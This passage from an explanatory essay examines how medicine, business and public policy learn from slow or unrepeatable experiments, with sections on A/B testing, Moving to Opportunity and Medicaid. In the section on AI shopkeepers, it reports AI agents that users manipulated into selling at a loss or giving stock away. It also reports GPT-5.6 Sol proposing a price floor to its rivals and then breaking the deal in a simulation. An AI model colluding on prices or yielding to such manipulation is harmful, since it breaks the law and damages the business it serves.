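Surrogates have worked much better for HIV. The virus causes the disease, and doctors can measure its level in the blood within weeks of starting treatment, so researchers can judge a new drug without waiting years for patients to fall ill or die. A surrogate is more trustworthy if the disease does its damage through the thing being measured and the drug has few other effects. Researchers often can't confirm either condition until they have run trials of several drugs that measure the final outcome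 itself.

### Getting an answer sooner

Adaptive trials use early results to change the rest of the trial, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. Platform trials test several treatments against a shared control group and can add new ones as they go. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments began in March 2020. By June, its results showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

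RECOVERY moved so fast because it had thousands of patients and needed only 28 days to learn whether each one survived. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib would gain much less from adapting. If it enrols patients at the rate estimated above, about 200 of the 320 will have joined by the time the first one completes 52 weeks. To adapt the trial sooner, the researchers would have to rely on 12-week results, despite their faults.

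Trials can also reuse placebo data from earlier trials. HCPLive (2026) describes a four-arm IPF trial with 257 patients that combined its own placebo results with data from three earlier trials. This can mean that fewer new patients have to receive a placebo, but it assumes that old and new placebo groups would fare alike. Over 12 weeks, the placebo group lost 70 millilitres of lung capacity in the ziritaxestat trial and 20 in the rentosertib trial, a difference large enough that it could make a useless drug look effective.

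In volunteer infection studies, researchers deliberately expose people to a disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. American regulators approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because of one such study, in which 134 volunteers drank the bacteria. The vaccine reduced moderate and severe cholera by 90% ten days after vaccination. An ordinary trial would have needed thousands of people in a place with an outbreak. The method is acceptable only when doctors can treat the disease reliably or it is mild in healthy adults, so researchers can't use it for IPF. They also learn little from it about people who are too frail to volunteer.

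Single-patient gene editing reduces the number of trials the most. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who couldn't clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare genetic fault. They had designed and made the treatment for his particular mutation in six months. Afterwards he could eat more protein with less medication.

With one patient and no control group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the treatment, and the edit would be hard to reverse if it caused harm later. But the doctors knew exactly which fault to correct, and the treatment could reach the liver, so they had much better reason to expect a benefit than a company testing a new target for IPF. Most common diseases don't have a single faulty gene to correct.

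Computer models of patients work best where researchers know the equations. In 2008 American regulators accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Developers could try a program on 300 virtual patients before testing it on real ones. Researchers understand fairly well how blood sugar and insulin behave, and they can check the simulator against measurements taken every few minutes. For lung scarring, the data are sparser and the causes less certain, so a virtual patient might only reflect the developers' assumptions about what TNIK does.

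The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has changed several of its rules to save time. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and human cells. This could speed up the work before phase 1, but whether it reduces failures depends on how well the new tests predict results in people. In June 2025 it introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve, which would save most of a year out of an average of 10.5 years.

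In November 2025 the FDA's leaders outlined a route to approval for treatments like the Philadelphia baby's, based on results in a few patients whose disease has a known cause. In early 2026 they said that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the two trials the agency had traditionally asked for. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones, so the supporting evidence has to make up for a risk of false success that is 40 times higher. The change will save more money than time, because companies often run both trials at once, as ziritaxestat's developer did.

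## Business: online tests and decisions made once

Insilico needed nine months to enrol 71 patients in its second trial of rentosertib. A popular website can enrol millions of people in an experiment in a week, and most of them never notice. In an online A/B test, the site randomly shows visitors either the current version of a page or a changed one, then compares how much the two groups click or buy. A firm deciding whether to build a factory or buy a competitor can't run such a test, because it makes the decision once and has no second copy of itself for comparison.

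### Bing's headline

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that within hours revenue rose enough to set off an alarm, which usually means a software error. The change took a few days of programming and raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing also spent over $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside its search results, but this had almost no effect on revenue or use.

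By 2017 Microsoft was running more than 10,000 tests a year across its products. About a third of the tested ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. Bing tested about 80% of proposed changes. At Bing and Google, only 10–20% of tests had positive results. Employees had proposed these changes because they expected them to work, so their judgement was a poor substitute for a test.

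Choosing what to measure is harder than running the test. Bing could earn more for a while by making its search results worse, because people would search again and click on more ads, but eventually they would switch to another search engine. Bing's analysts therefore looked for changes that let people finish a task with fewer searches and brought them back more often. These measures are also proxies, and Kohavi and Thomke recommend revising them every year.

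### How many customers a test needs

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 16*σ*² / Δ²

*σ*² is the variance of the outcome between people, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, with the 2 included because both groups' averages are noisy. As with self-driving cars, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because a change could either help or hurt.

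If 5% of visitors buy something, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A 10% relative gain would raise the rate to 5.5%, so Δ is 0.005 and each group needs about 30,000 people. A 1% gain would raise it to 5.05%, and each group needs about 3 million. Mature websites mostly look for gains of around 1% or less, so even Microsoft and Google don't have as many users as they would like.

A test that is too small can also mislead. With 30,000 people per group, a gain is statistically significant only if it measures at least 7%. If the true gain is 1%, every statistically significant gain overstates it at least sevenfold. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) found that large tests of one design idea, rounded shapes, showed little or no effect on clicks.

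Some experimenters make the problem worse by p-hacking, for example by stopping a test as soon as its result looks significant. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that 57% of experimenters p-hacked in a sample of more than 2,000 commercial tests. About 70% of the changes they tested had no real effect.

### Advertising: a million people and still no answer

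Advertisers want to know whether an ad earns more than it costs. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the 95% confidence interval for the return on ad spending was typically more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose test showed a 20% return couldn't rule out a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%.

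The reason is that people's spending varies enormously. In a typical retail campaign from the 2013 version of the study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, customers spent $7 on average during the test, with a standard deviation of $75. Most bought nothing, and a few bought a lot. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales was profit. To break even, the ads had to raise sales by 28 cents a person, and to earn a 10% return, by 30.8 cents. By the rule above, detecting that difference of 2.8 cents takes

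16 × 75² / 0.028² ≈ 115 million people per group,

or over two thirds of the American population for both groups together. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger.

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is much less reliable than running a controlled experiment, because advertisers aim their ads at likely customers. Yahoo once used such a comparison to estimate that its display ads increased searches for a brand by 871% to 1,198%. In a controlled experiment, the increase was 5.4%, according to Kohavi and Thomke.

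These results apply to big, established firms. A new company with few customers might see its sales double after a campaign, which is easy to detect. But a large retailer can run many cheap advertising trials and still not learn much, because each person's purchases contain so little information about the ad's effect.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A firm with a fixed number of users can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) shows that the better choice depends on how rare very good ideas are.

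Suppose a site has 100 million users to test on. It could run five tests with 20 million users each, or 100 tests with one million each. The smallest effect a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size, so it is about 4.5 times as large in the smaller tests. Suppose also that the share of ideas with an effect above *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>. A low *α* means very large effects are fairly common, which statisticians call a fat tail.

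| *α* | Successes found by the small tests, relative to the large ones | Total gain, relative to the large ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 times | 9.5 times |
| 3 | 0.22 times | equal |
| 4 | 0.05 times | 0.22 times |

This sketch leaves out false positives and treats effects too small to detect as worthless, but its dividing line is *α* = 3, as in the full theory. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated from about 1,505 Bing tests that *α* was between 1 and 2. They concluded that the average Bing test, with about 20 million users, was larger than necessary. Bing could have run 20% more tests just by not rejecting ideas beforehand.

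The advice holds only if the firm has plenty of untested ideas that are about as good as the ones it already tests. Small tests are also bad at detecting slight harm, and a hundred slightly harmful changes can add up. The advice doesn't help a firm that makes one large acquisition in ten years.

### One factory, one merger

Bing can withdraw a bad headline in minutes, but a firm that has built a factory in the wrong place can't get most of its money back. The results may take years to appear, and by then demand, competitors and interest rates have also changed. The American retailer Target opened 124 stores in Canada in 2013 and announced in January 2015 that it was closing all its Canadian stores. The plan failed, but we can't tell from one failure whether a slower start would have saved it.

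Managers considering a merger can look at what happened to other firms. But if the effect of mergers on firms' value has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting an average gain of 5 points takes 576 mergers and 576 similar firms that didn't merge. Even then the comparison could mislead, because firms choose whether to merge, much as advertisers choose who sees an ad. It would also estimate only the average effect, which may differ from the effect of the particular merger a manager is considering.

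Pilots are the closest substitute for an experiment. In 2008, Microsoft tested opening Hotmail in a new browser tab on about 900,000 British users, and clicks on its home page rose by 8.9%. It released the change only in Britain, then repeated the test on 2.7 million Americans two years later before releasing it worldwide. A retailer has far fewer shops than Microsoft has users. If sales growth varies between shops with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points from a new layout takes 64 shops with the layout and 64 without. A pilot in one shop can't measure such a gain, though the firm can still learn that the shelves don't fit or that deliveries arrive late. Firms also tend to choose good managers and promising sites for their pilots, so the results can look better than those of a full launch.

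Staged investment means paying for a small first step and continuing only if it goes well. Suppose a $100 million factory has a 30% chance of bringing in $250 million and otherwise brings in nothing. Building it immediately loses $25 million on average. If the firm first builds a $10 million pilot plant that always predicts the outcome correctly, it gains $35 million on average. The average gain falls to $12 million if the pilot is right 80% of the time, and to $0.5 million if it is right 70% of the time. Staging therefore helps most when the first step reliably predicts how the full project will turn out. It works badly when the main uncertainty appears only at full size, such as whether competitors will cut their prices. Waiting can be valuable before a choice that a firm can't undo, but a competitor may take the market in the meantime.

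Managers also reason by analogy with earlier projects. The comparison can correct an optimistic budget if they include all similar projects, but they are more likely to have heard of the successes. In general, the evidence for pilots, staging and analogies is much weaker than for A/B testing. Firms almost never randomise large decisions, so researchers can't cleanly compare those that used a method with those that didn't. Lewis and Rao mention a randomised trial of management consulting, which found a positive effect but couldn't measure the return precisely. The record at Bing is still a reason for caution, because if experts are wrong about most of the small ideas they can test, they are probably wrong about many large ones too, even if they study those more carefully.

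### Simulated customers

A simulated customer is a language model told to respond as a particular kind of person. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes a system that builds these personas from data, shows them two versions of an ad or web page, and predicts how much better one would do with real people. A simulated test could take minutes and wouldn't use up real visitors.

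*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026), a study from Spotify, treats the model's answers like a surrogate endpoint in medicine. On a public archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy, the raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect that headlines had on people. A firm that used this estimate to size its real test would recruit 6.6 times as many people as it needed. Calibration, which uses results from real people to correct the simulated answers, closed the gap. A website with thousands of past tests can calibrate its simulated customers this way, but a firm entering its first foreign market has no such results.

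A high accuracy score can also be meaningless. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that in most publicly available A/B tests, the new version won. A program that always picks the new version gets 75–85% of them right but is useless for making decisions. At Bing, where new versions helped 10–20% of the time, the same program would be wrong about most ideas. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and compared them with real outcomes over six weeks. Most results were negative. One method, which made predictions only when the model was confident, passed the first tests but was inconclusive on new data.

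Simulated customers may be more useful alongside a real test. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) is about designing tests that benefit from good predictions and stay reliable when the predictions are bad. A simple way to do this is to predict each visitor's purchases before the test, then subtract a suitably scaled prediction from the outcome. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, this removes a quarter of the variance, so the test for a 1% gain needs 2.3 million people per group instead of 3 million. Bad predictions wouldn't reduce the number of people needed, but they wouldn't bias the result either, because visitors are still assigned to versions at random.

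### AI shopkeepers

Developers have also put language models in charge of whole businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock and set the prices, but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost.

In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, Anthropic largely eliminated loss-making weeks and opened shops in New York and London. But the company kept changing the system, so the results don't show which changes helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and that it still had trouble with the law. Another AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give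 away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A simulation lets developers repeat the exercise. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop. Each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit it, and its score is the average of five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version in which three models competed. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. People can go to prison for price fixing in America, so a strategy that does well in the simulation could be disastrous for a real firm.

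Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with an AI manager called Luna, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. The rent is $7,500 a month, and Luna estimated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

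After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and just over $60,000 of the budget was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the AI had cost about $20,000 and Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The true loss may be larger, because these figures imply total spending of just under $60,000, and rent and AI fees alone would come to $57,500, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages.

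Luna was also a lenient manager. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and Andon Labs had to step in several times over labour law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written and forgotten.

The shop is good evidence that an AI manager can hire staff, order stock and keep a business open for months, and that this one made expensive mistakes. Nobody knows whether a person would have made money in the same place. Andon Labs also plans to replace the model whenever a better one comes out, so the shop's later results will combine the work of several managers. If profits at similar shops varied with a standard deviation of 50% of the average, it would take 400 shops run by AI and 400 run by people to show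 that the AI managers earned 10% more.

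## Public policy: experiments that take decades and cannot be rerun

The owner of an AI-run shop can see within months that it is losing money, but a government that helps a family move to a better neighbourhood has to wait about 20 years to learn how the move affected the earnings of a child who was four at the time. In 1994 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered poor families help with moving by lottery. For well over a decade, researchers found no effect on earnings. Once the younger children had grown up, those whose families had moved were earning about 31% more.

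### Moving to Opportunity

Congress authorised the experiment in 1992, according to HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation*. Between 1994 and 1998, 4,604 families joined in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or subsidised housing in areas where at least 40% of people were poor. The lottery placed each family in one of three groups:

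- The experimental group received a voucher towards private rent, along with advice on finding a home. For the first year, families could use the voucher only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%.
- A second group received an ordinary voucher that they could use anywhere.
- The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Many families never used their vouchers. Among children under 13, 48% of those in the experimental group moved with one. Families who moved may differ from those who stayed, so comparing movers with the control group would be misleading. Researchers instead compare everyone who was offered a voucher with the control group, then adjust for how many moved:

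effect of moving ≈ effect of the offer / share who moved

This assumes that an unused voucher had no effect.

Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013) examined the families 10 to 15 years after they joined. Adults in the voucher groups had better physical and mental health, but the researchers detected no effect on economic outcomes or on young people's schooling. In Third Way's *Moving to Opportunity*, one of the experiment's researchers used its results to question whether living in concentrated poverty lowers people's earnings.

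Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2015), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records up to 2012. They studied children who were at least 24 by then and grouped them by their age when the family joined.

| Age at the start | Effect of the experimental offer on yearly earnings | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | +$1,624 | Yes |
| 13 to 18 | −$967 | No |
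| Adults | −$354 | No |

Moving raised the younger children's earnings by an estimated $3,477 a year, compared with average earnings of $11,270 in the control group. The offer also raised college attendance from 16.5% to 19%. Moving may have hurt the older children slightly, perhaps because they lost their friends and had little time left to benefit from the new area.

Earlier researchers had looked for effects by sex, race and city, and anyone who checks enough groups will find an effect by chance. Chetty and colleagues therefore reshuffled the lottery results 5,000 times on a computer and searched 12 groups each time. Fewer than 1% of the reshuffled lotteries produced a group with equally strong results on all five main outcomes. The researchers had also predicted the age pattern from a study of five million families who had moved outside any experiment. Together, the test and the prediction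 make the gain for younger children convincing. The reason for the gain is less certain, because children who moved at a younger age also spent longer in the new neighbourhood, and the experiment can't separate the effect of age from the effect of time spent there.

### How the early results misled

The earlier studies had combined younger and older children, so gains and losses cancelled out. They also measured earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, before the younger children's gains had appeared. If researchers had looked only at younger children who had reached 24 by 2008, they would have had 552 observations, too few for a precise estimate.

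Those 552 observations were also unrepresentative. Anyone who was 24 in 2008 was at least ten when the experiment began, so the first results for younger children came from those who had moved between the ages of ten and twelve. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the offer raised yearly earnings by about

$4,823 − $364 × age at the start.

This gives $819 for an 11-year-old and $2,639 for a six-year-old. The youngest children gained the most, but researchers had to wait the longest to see their gains.

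Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that the vouchers raise children's later earnings. It assumes that a study will detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After one study finds no effect, the learner lowers the probability to 17%. After a second study, which it treats as independent, also finds none, the probability falls to 4%, low enough that a sensible government would spend its money on something else.

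But at 21, even the children who later gained were not yet earning more. A study at that age was about equally likely to find no effect on earnings whether or not the vouchers worked, so by Bayes' rule the learner should hardly have changed its estimate. Its calculation was correct, but it assumed the wrong feedback delay. With that assumption, enrolling a million families would only have made it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

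The children's results as teenagers would have been even more misleading. Boys who had moved when young did somewhat worse than the control group in education and risky behaviour during their teens. As adults, the boys who had been offered the experimental voucher earned about $1,700 a year more than the control group, about the same gain as for girls.

Researchers needed time and good records to get the final answer, but not a new trial. HUD had collected Social Security numbers before the lottery, and researchers could match 99% of the valid ones to tax data. Most of the delay was unavoidable, but a learner who already suspected that years of childhood in a better area mattered would have known to keep waiting.

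Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a young child raises lifetime earnings by $302,000, before discounting. For a family with two young children, the extra federal tax on those earnings would be worth $22,400 at the time of the move, while the advice that helped the family move cost $3,783. The earnings and tax estimates both assume that a gain measured in people's mid-twenties lasts for the rest of their careers.

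### Fifty years of health insurance experiments

Health insurance affects doctor's visits within months, but its effect on how long people live is much harder to measure. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment on the effects of insurance that the RAND Corporation ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND randomly assigned 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members, to different insurance plans for three to five years. One plan paid for all care, and the others charged families 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly limit. The experiment cost roughly $295 million in 2011 dollars, or about $38,000 per participant, according to a review, *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013).

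People who paid 95% of their bills spent about 30% less than those with free care. They cut back on effective and ineffective treatment alike, but on average their health didn't suffer. The poorest and sickest 6%, however, did better with free care on four of the 30 conditions measured. Testing 30 conditions should produce one or two false positives, so some of these results could be luck. The most important result was that free care lowered blood pressure among poor patients with hypertension, enough to reduce their projected risk of death by about 10%. The experiment was too small and short to measure the effect on deaths directly.

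Everyone in the RAND experiment had some insurance, so it couldn't measure what happens to people who have none. In 2008 Oregon had room for only some of the people who wanted to join Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, so it drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. This gave researchers a randomised trial whose treatment they didn't have to pay for.

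For *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), Baicker, Taubman and colleagues interviewed and examined 12,229 people about two years after Oregon's Medicaid lottery. Medicaid reduced the share who screened positive for depression from 30% to about 21%. It almost eliminated medical bills above 30% of a person's income, and raised medical spending by about 35%. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar didn't improve significantly.

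The estimates for physical health were often too imprecise to show whether Medicaid helped. In the control group, 16.3% of people had high blood pressure. The 95% interval for Medicaid's effect on that rate ran from a fall of 7.2 percentage points, which would be a large success, to a rise of 4.5. Doctors would expect the extra diabetes medication to lower average blood sugar by 0.05 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11, so the study could have missed a benefit of that size.

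One reason is that many lottery winners never applied or turned out not to qualify, so winning increased coverage by only 24 percentage points. Detecting a given effect of insurance therefore took about 17 times as many people as it would have if every winner had enrolled and no loser had. A combined measure of heart risk was more informative, ruling out a reduction of more than 20% in predicted ten-year risk.

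Researchers couldn't get a clearer answer by following the same people for longer. After two years the state offered Medicaid to those who had lost the lottery, according to an interview published by ASHEcon, an association of health economists. The offer was good for them, but it ended the comparison between winners and losers.

Much larger studies have since found an effect on deaths. In 2017 the US tax authority sent letters about insurance to 3.9 million randomly chosen people who had paid a penalty for not having it. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin found in *Health Insurance and Mortality* that the letters increased coverage and that the added coverage reduced deaths among middle-aged adults over the following two years. They call this the first experimental evidence that health insurance reduces mortality.

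States also expanded Medicaid at different times, and some didn't expand it at all, so researchers could compare states without running an experiment. NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises a study by Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer that followed 37.5 million adults. Enrolment rose by 12 percentage points more in the states that expanded, and mortality fell by 2.5% relative to the others. If only new enrollees benefited, their risk of death fell by about 2.5%/0.12, or 21%.

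Economists call this a natural experiment, because events outside the researchers' control created something like a treatment group and a control group. It had 3,000 times as many people as the Oregon examinations, but nobody assigned the states at random. If the states that expanded Medicaid would have had healthier residents by 2022 anyway, the estimate is too high. The results from the letters are reassuring on this point, at least for middle-aged adults. On crime, randomised evidence disagreed with most natural experiments. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, by Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, found no significant effect in Oregon, and its confidence intervals rule out most of the reductions that non-randomised studies had reported.

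### Why governments rarely get a second try

A policy trial is harder to repeat than a chemistry experiment because it needs a government that is willing to run it, and that willingness may not last. After residents of Baltimore's suburbs protested against Moving to Opportunity, Congress cancelled the money for expanding it.

Repeating an experiment can also be unethical. A lottery is easy to defend when a state has fewer places than applicants, but much harder when the state has room for everyone. The better the evidence that a policy works, the harder it is to justify a control group, even if researchers still need one to learn how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

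Even an exact copy of an old trial would test something different. Brook and colleagues point out that medicine has changed so much since 1982 that nobody can know whether their experiment would give the same results today. Small differences in who takes part also affect the results. Chetty and colleagues cite a voucher lottery in Chicago for families already in private housing, which had little effect on children's long-term outcomes. Those families often used the voucher to rent a better home in the same neighbourhood.

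Some effects appear only when a policy covers everyone. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 households, of which 80 are poor. If five poor families arrive, the poverty rate rises from 8% to 8.5%. If 100 arrive, it rises to 16%, and the neighbourhood no longer qualifies under the voucher rules. Rents may also rise. A trial with a few thousand families in five large cities can't measure these effects. The Oregon lottery also couldn't show whether doctors would cope with a large increase in patients, because the winners were a small share of the state's uninsured.

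*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues) is the closest thing to a second Moving to Opportunity. The trial, which began in 2018, covered several hundred families in the Seattle area. All the families could get vouchers, and a randomly chosen group also received help finding and renting a home. The help raised the share who moved to areas where poor children tend to do well from 15% to 53%. The researchers had this result within about two years because they measured where families moved. They don't yet know whether the children will earn more.

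### Early sites and published successes

Even when a government can repeat a trial many times, results from the first few places may be misleading. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomised trials of letters from the company Opower that compared a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten trials substantially overstated the savings in the next 101, even after adjusting for detailed household information.

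The first power companies to sign up tended to serve environmentally minded areas, where customers responded more strongly, and they began with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. The places that volunteer for a new policy are often those where it works best, so even ten sound, successful trials may not show how well it would work elsewhere, though that many replications would normally be excellent evidence. Moving to Opportunity ran in five cities, and most social experiments run in fewer.

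Published results can be exaggerated in the same direction. A nudge changes how people are offered a choice, for example through a clearer letter or a reminder, without changing prices or options. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large American organisations that design nudges for governments.

| Source of the trials | Average increase in take-up | Relative to the control group |
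|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

They attribute about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for significant results, which tend to be exaggerated in small trials, as they are in small online tests. Most of the rest came from the kinds of nudge tested. Governments mostly sent letters and emails, while academics could often do more, such as changing the default option.

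A minister who read only the journals would expect a new nudge to work about six times as well as it probably would. An AI system that learned about policy from published papers would make the same mistake unless it corrected for the trials missing from the journals. The government trials were still worth running, because a gain of 1.4 points is useful if it costs little more than rewriting a letter, and the nudge units tested their ideas on 23 million people.

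### One economy and a dozen recessions

A central bank can't give half the country a higher interest rate and compare the results. The United States had 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020, with different causes and government responses. The bank also chooses its policy in response to the economy. If it cuts rates whenever it expects a recession, cuts will often come just before recessions, and a naive learner could conclude that the cuts cause them.

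Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, explain how economists try to get around this. They asked prominent colleagues for the most convincing evidence that monetary policy affects the real economy, meaning output and jobs as well as prices. The usual answers were three historical episodes:

- In the Great Depression, the American central bank, the Federal Reserve, let the money supply collapse.
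- In the early 1980s, its chairman Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation, and a deep recession followed.
- In 1973, the system of fixed exchange rates broke down. Exchange rates adjusted for prices immediately began to vary much more, which is hard to explain if monetary arrangements affect only prices.

These events are large enough to see without much statistical analysis. But each happened only once, alongside other events such as bank failures in the 1930s and high oil prices around 1980.

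A more controlled method uses unexpected changes in interest rates. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point and the increase is half a point, the unexpected quarter point can't be a response to news that investors already had. Economists measure how much market interest rates change over about 30 minutes around the announcement, when little else is likely to happen. This gives good evidence about the effect on bond prices, which react at once.

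Unexpected changes in a central bank's interest rate give weak evidence about how rates affect output, which responds over a year or more while many other things affect it. Suppose an unexpected rise of one full point would lower output by 1%, but typical surprises are only 0.05 points and output varies by 2% for other reasons. Detecting the effect reliably would then take about 12,500 announcements. At eight a year, policy and institutions would have to stay unchanged for more than 1,500 years. Investors may also take an unexpected rise as a sign that the bank knows the economy is stronger than they thought, which would partly hide the harm the rise does.

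Natural experiments between regions offer more data. When the American government increases military spending, some states receive much more of it than others. Nakamura and Steinsson found that an extra dollar of this spending raised output in a state by about $1.50 relative to other states. A finance minister can't infer from this what an extra dollar would do for the whole country. The Federal Reserve might raise interest rates in response, and the comparison wouldn't capture the effect because every state would face the same higher rate. Economists need a model to estimate the national effect from the regional one, and their estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions.

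Researchers who rely on natural experiments also have to wait for the right event. Economists can study tax changes and bank failures that have happened, but they have no record of the effects of a policy that no country has tried. Nor can they cause a tax change or a bank failure to distinguish between two theories, as an automated laboratory can run a reaction.

### Tax policy in a simulated economy

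A simulated economy can run as often as its designers like. Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce (2020) built one in *The AI Economist*. In its main version, four simulated workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each uses reinforcement learning to learn how to earn more while working less. A separate program, the planner, sets tax rates for each income bracket and shares out the revenue equally. The planner learns too, which makes training unstable, because every change in the taxes changes how the workers behave and therefore which taxes are best.

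The planner's main reward was

equality × total income,

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one worker has everything. If the four workers have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, equality is 0.67 and the reward is 67. If taxes reduce the total from 100 to 90 but leave the workers with 18, 21, 24 and 27, equality is 0.89 and the reward rises to 80.

The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than taxes based on a leading formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers had learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

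The researchers then tried one of the planner's tax schedules on people recruited online, who played a simpler version of the game for money. The schedule balanced equality and income about as well as Saez's formula, so most of its advantage had disappeared. It is still impressive that taxes designed for simulated workers did no worse with real ones. But the players had the same few tasks as the simulated workers and finished quickly. They couldn't train for a different career, move abroad or vote the planner out, and such responses help make real tax reforms hard to predict.

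Improving the simulation would require knowing how people respond to taxes over many years, which is what governments wanted to find out. Such a simulator is probably most useful for finding loopholes. If simulated workers find a way to avoid a proposed tax, real accountants may find it too, and legislators can close the loophole before passing the law.

### Predicting experiments with language models

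Language models offer another way to avoid a trial, since they were trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In these experiments, randomly chosen groups of people read different texts and then answer questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as many different kinds of Americans and compared its average answers for each text.

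The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. For studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so the model hadn't simply memorised the results. It also predicted the results better than ordinary people did. It overestimated the size of the effects, though researchers can correct for that with past results, as firms do with simulated customers.

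Accuracy was considerably lower on a second set of large studies, some of which measured real behaviour such as vaccination or going to the gym. These studies compared many ways of encouraging the same behaviour, so the model had to distinguish between similar treatments, which is closer to the choice an official usually faces. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) moved further from surveys by testing a system on more than 270 field experiments from economics. The system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly, but was less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

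There is good evidence that language models can predict how people will respond to a new message on the day they read it, and some evidence that they can predict simple changes in behaviour. A government could use these predictions to discard weak versions of a letter before testing the best ones on real people. The survey experiments included treatments that were new to the model, but a new text is a much smaller step than a new kind of tax or school system. Those experiments also measured outcomes within minutes, and the studies of real behaviour generally ran for weeks or months.

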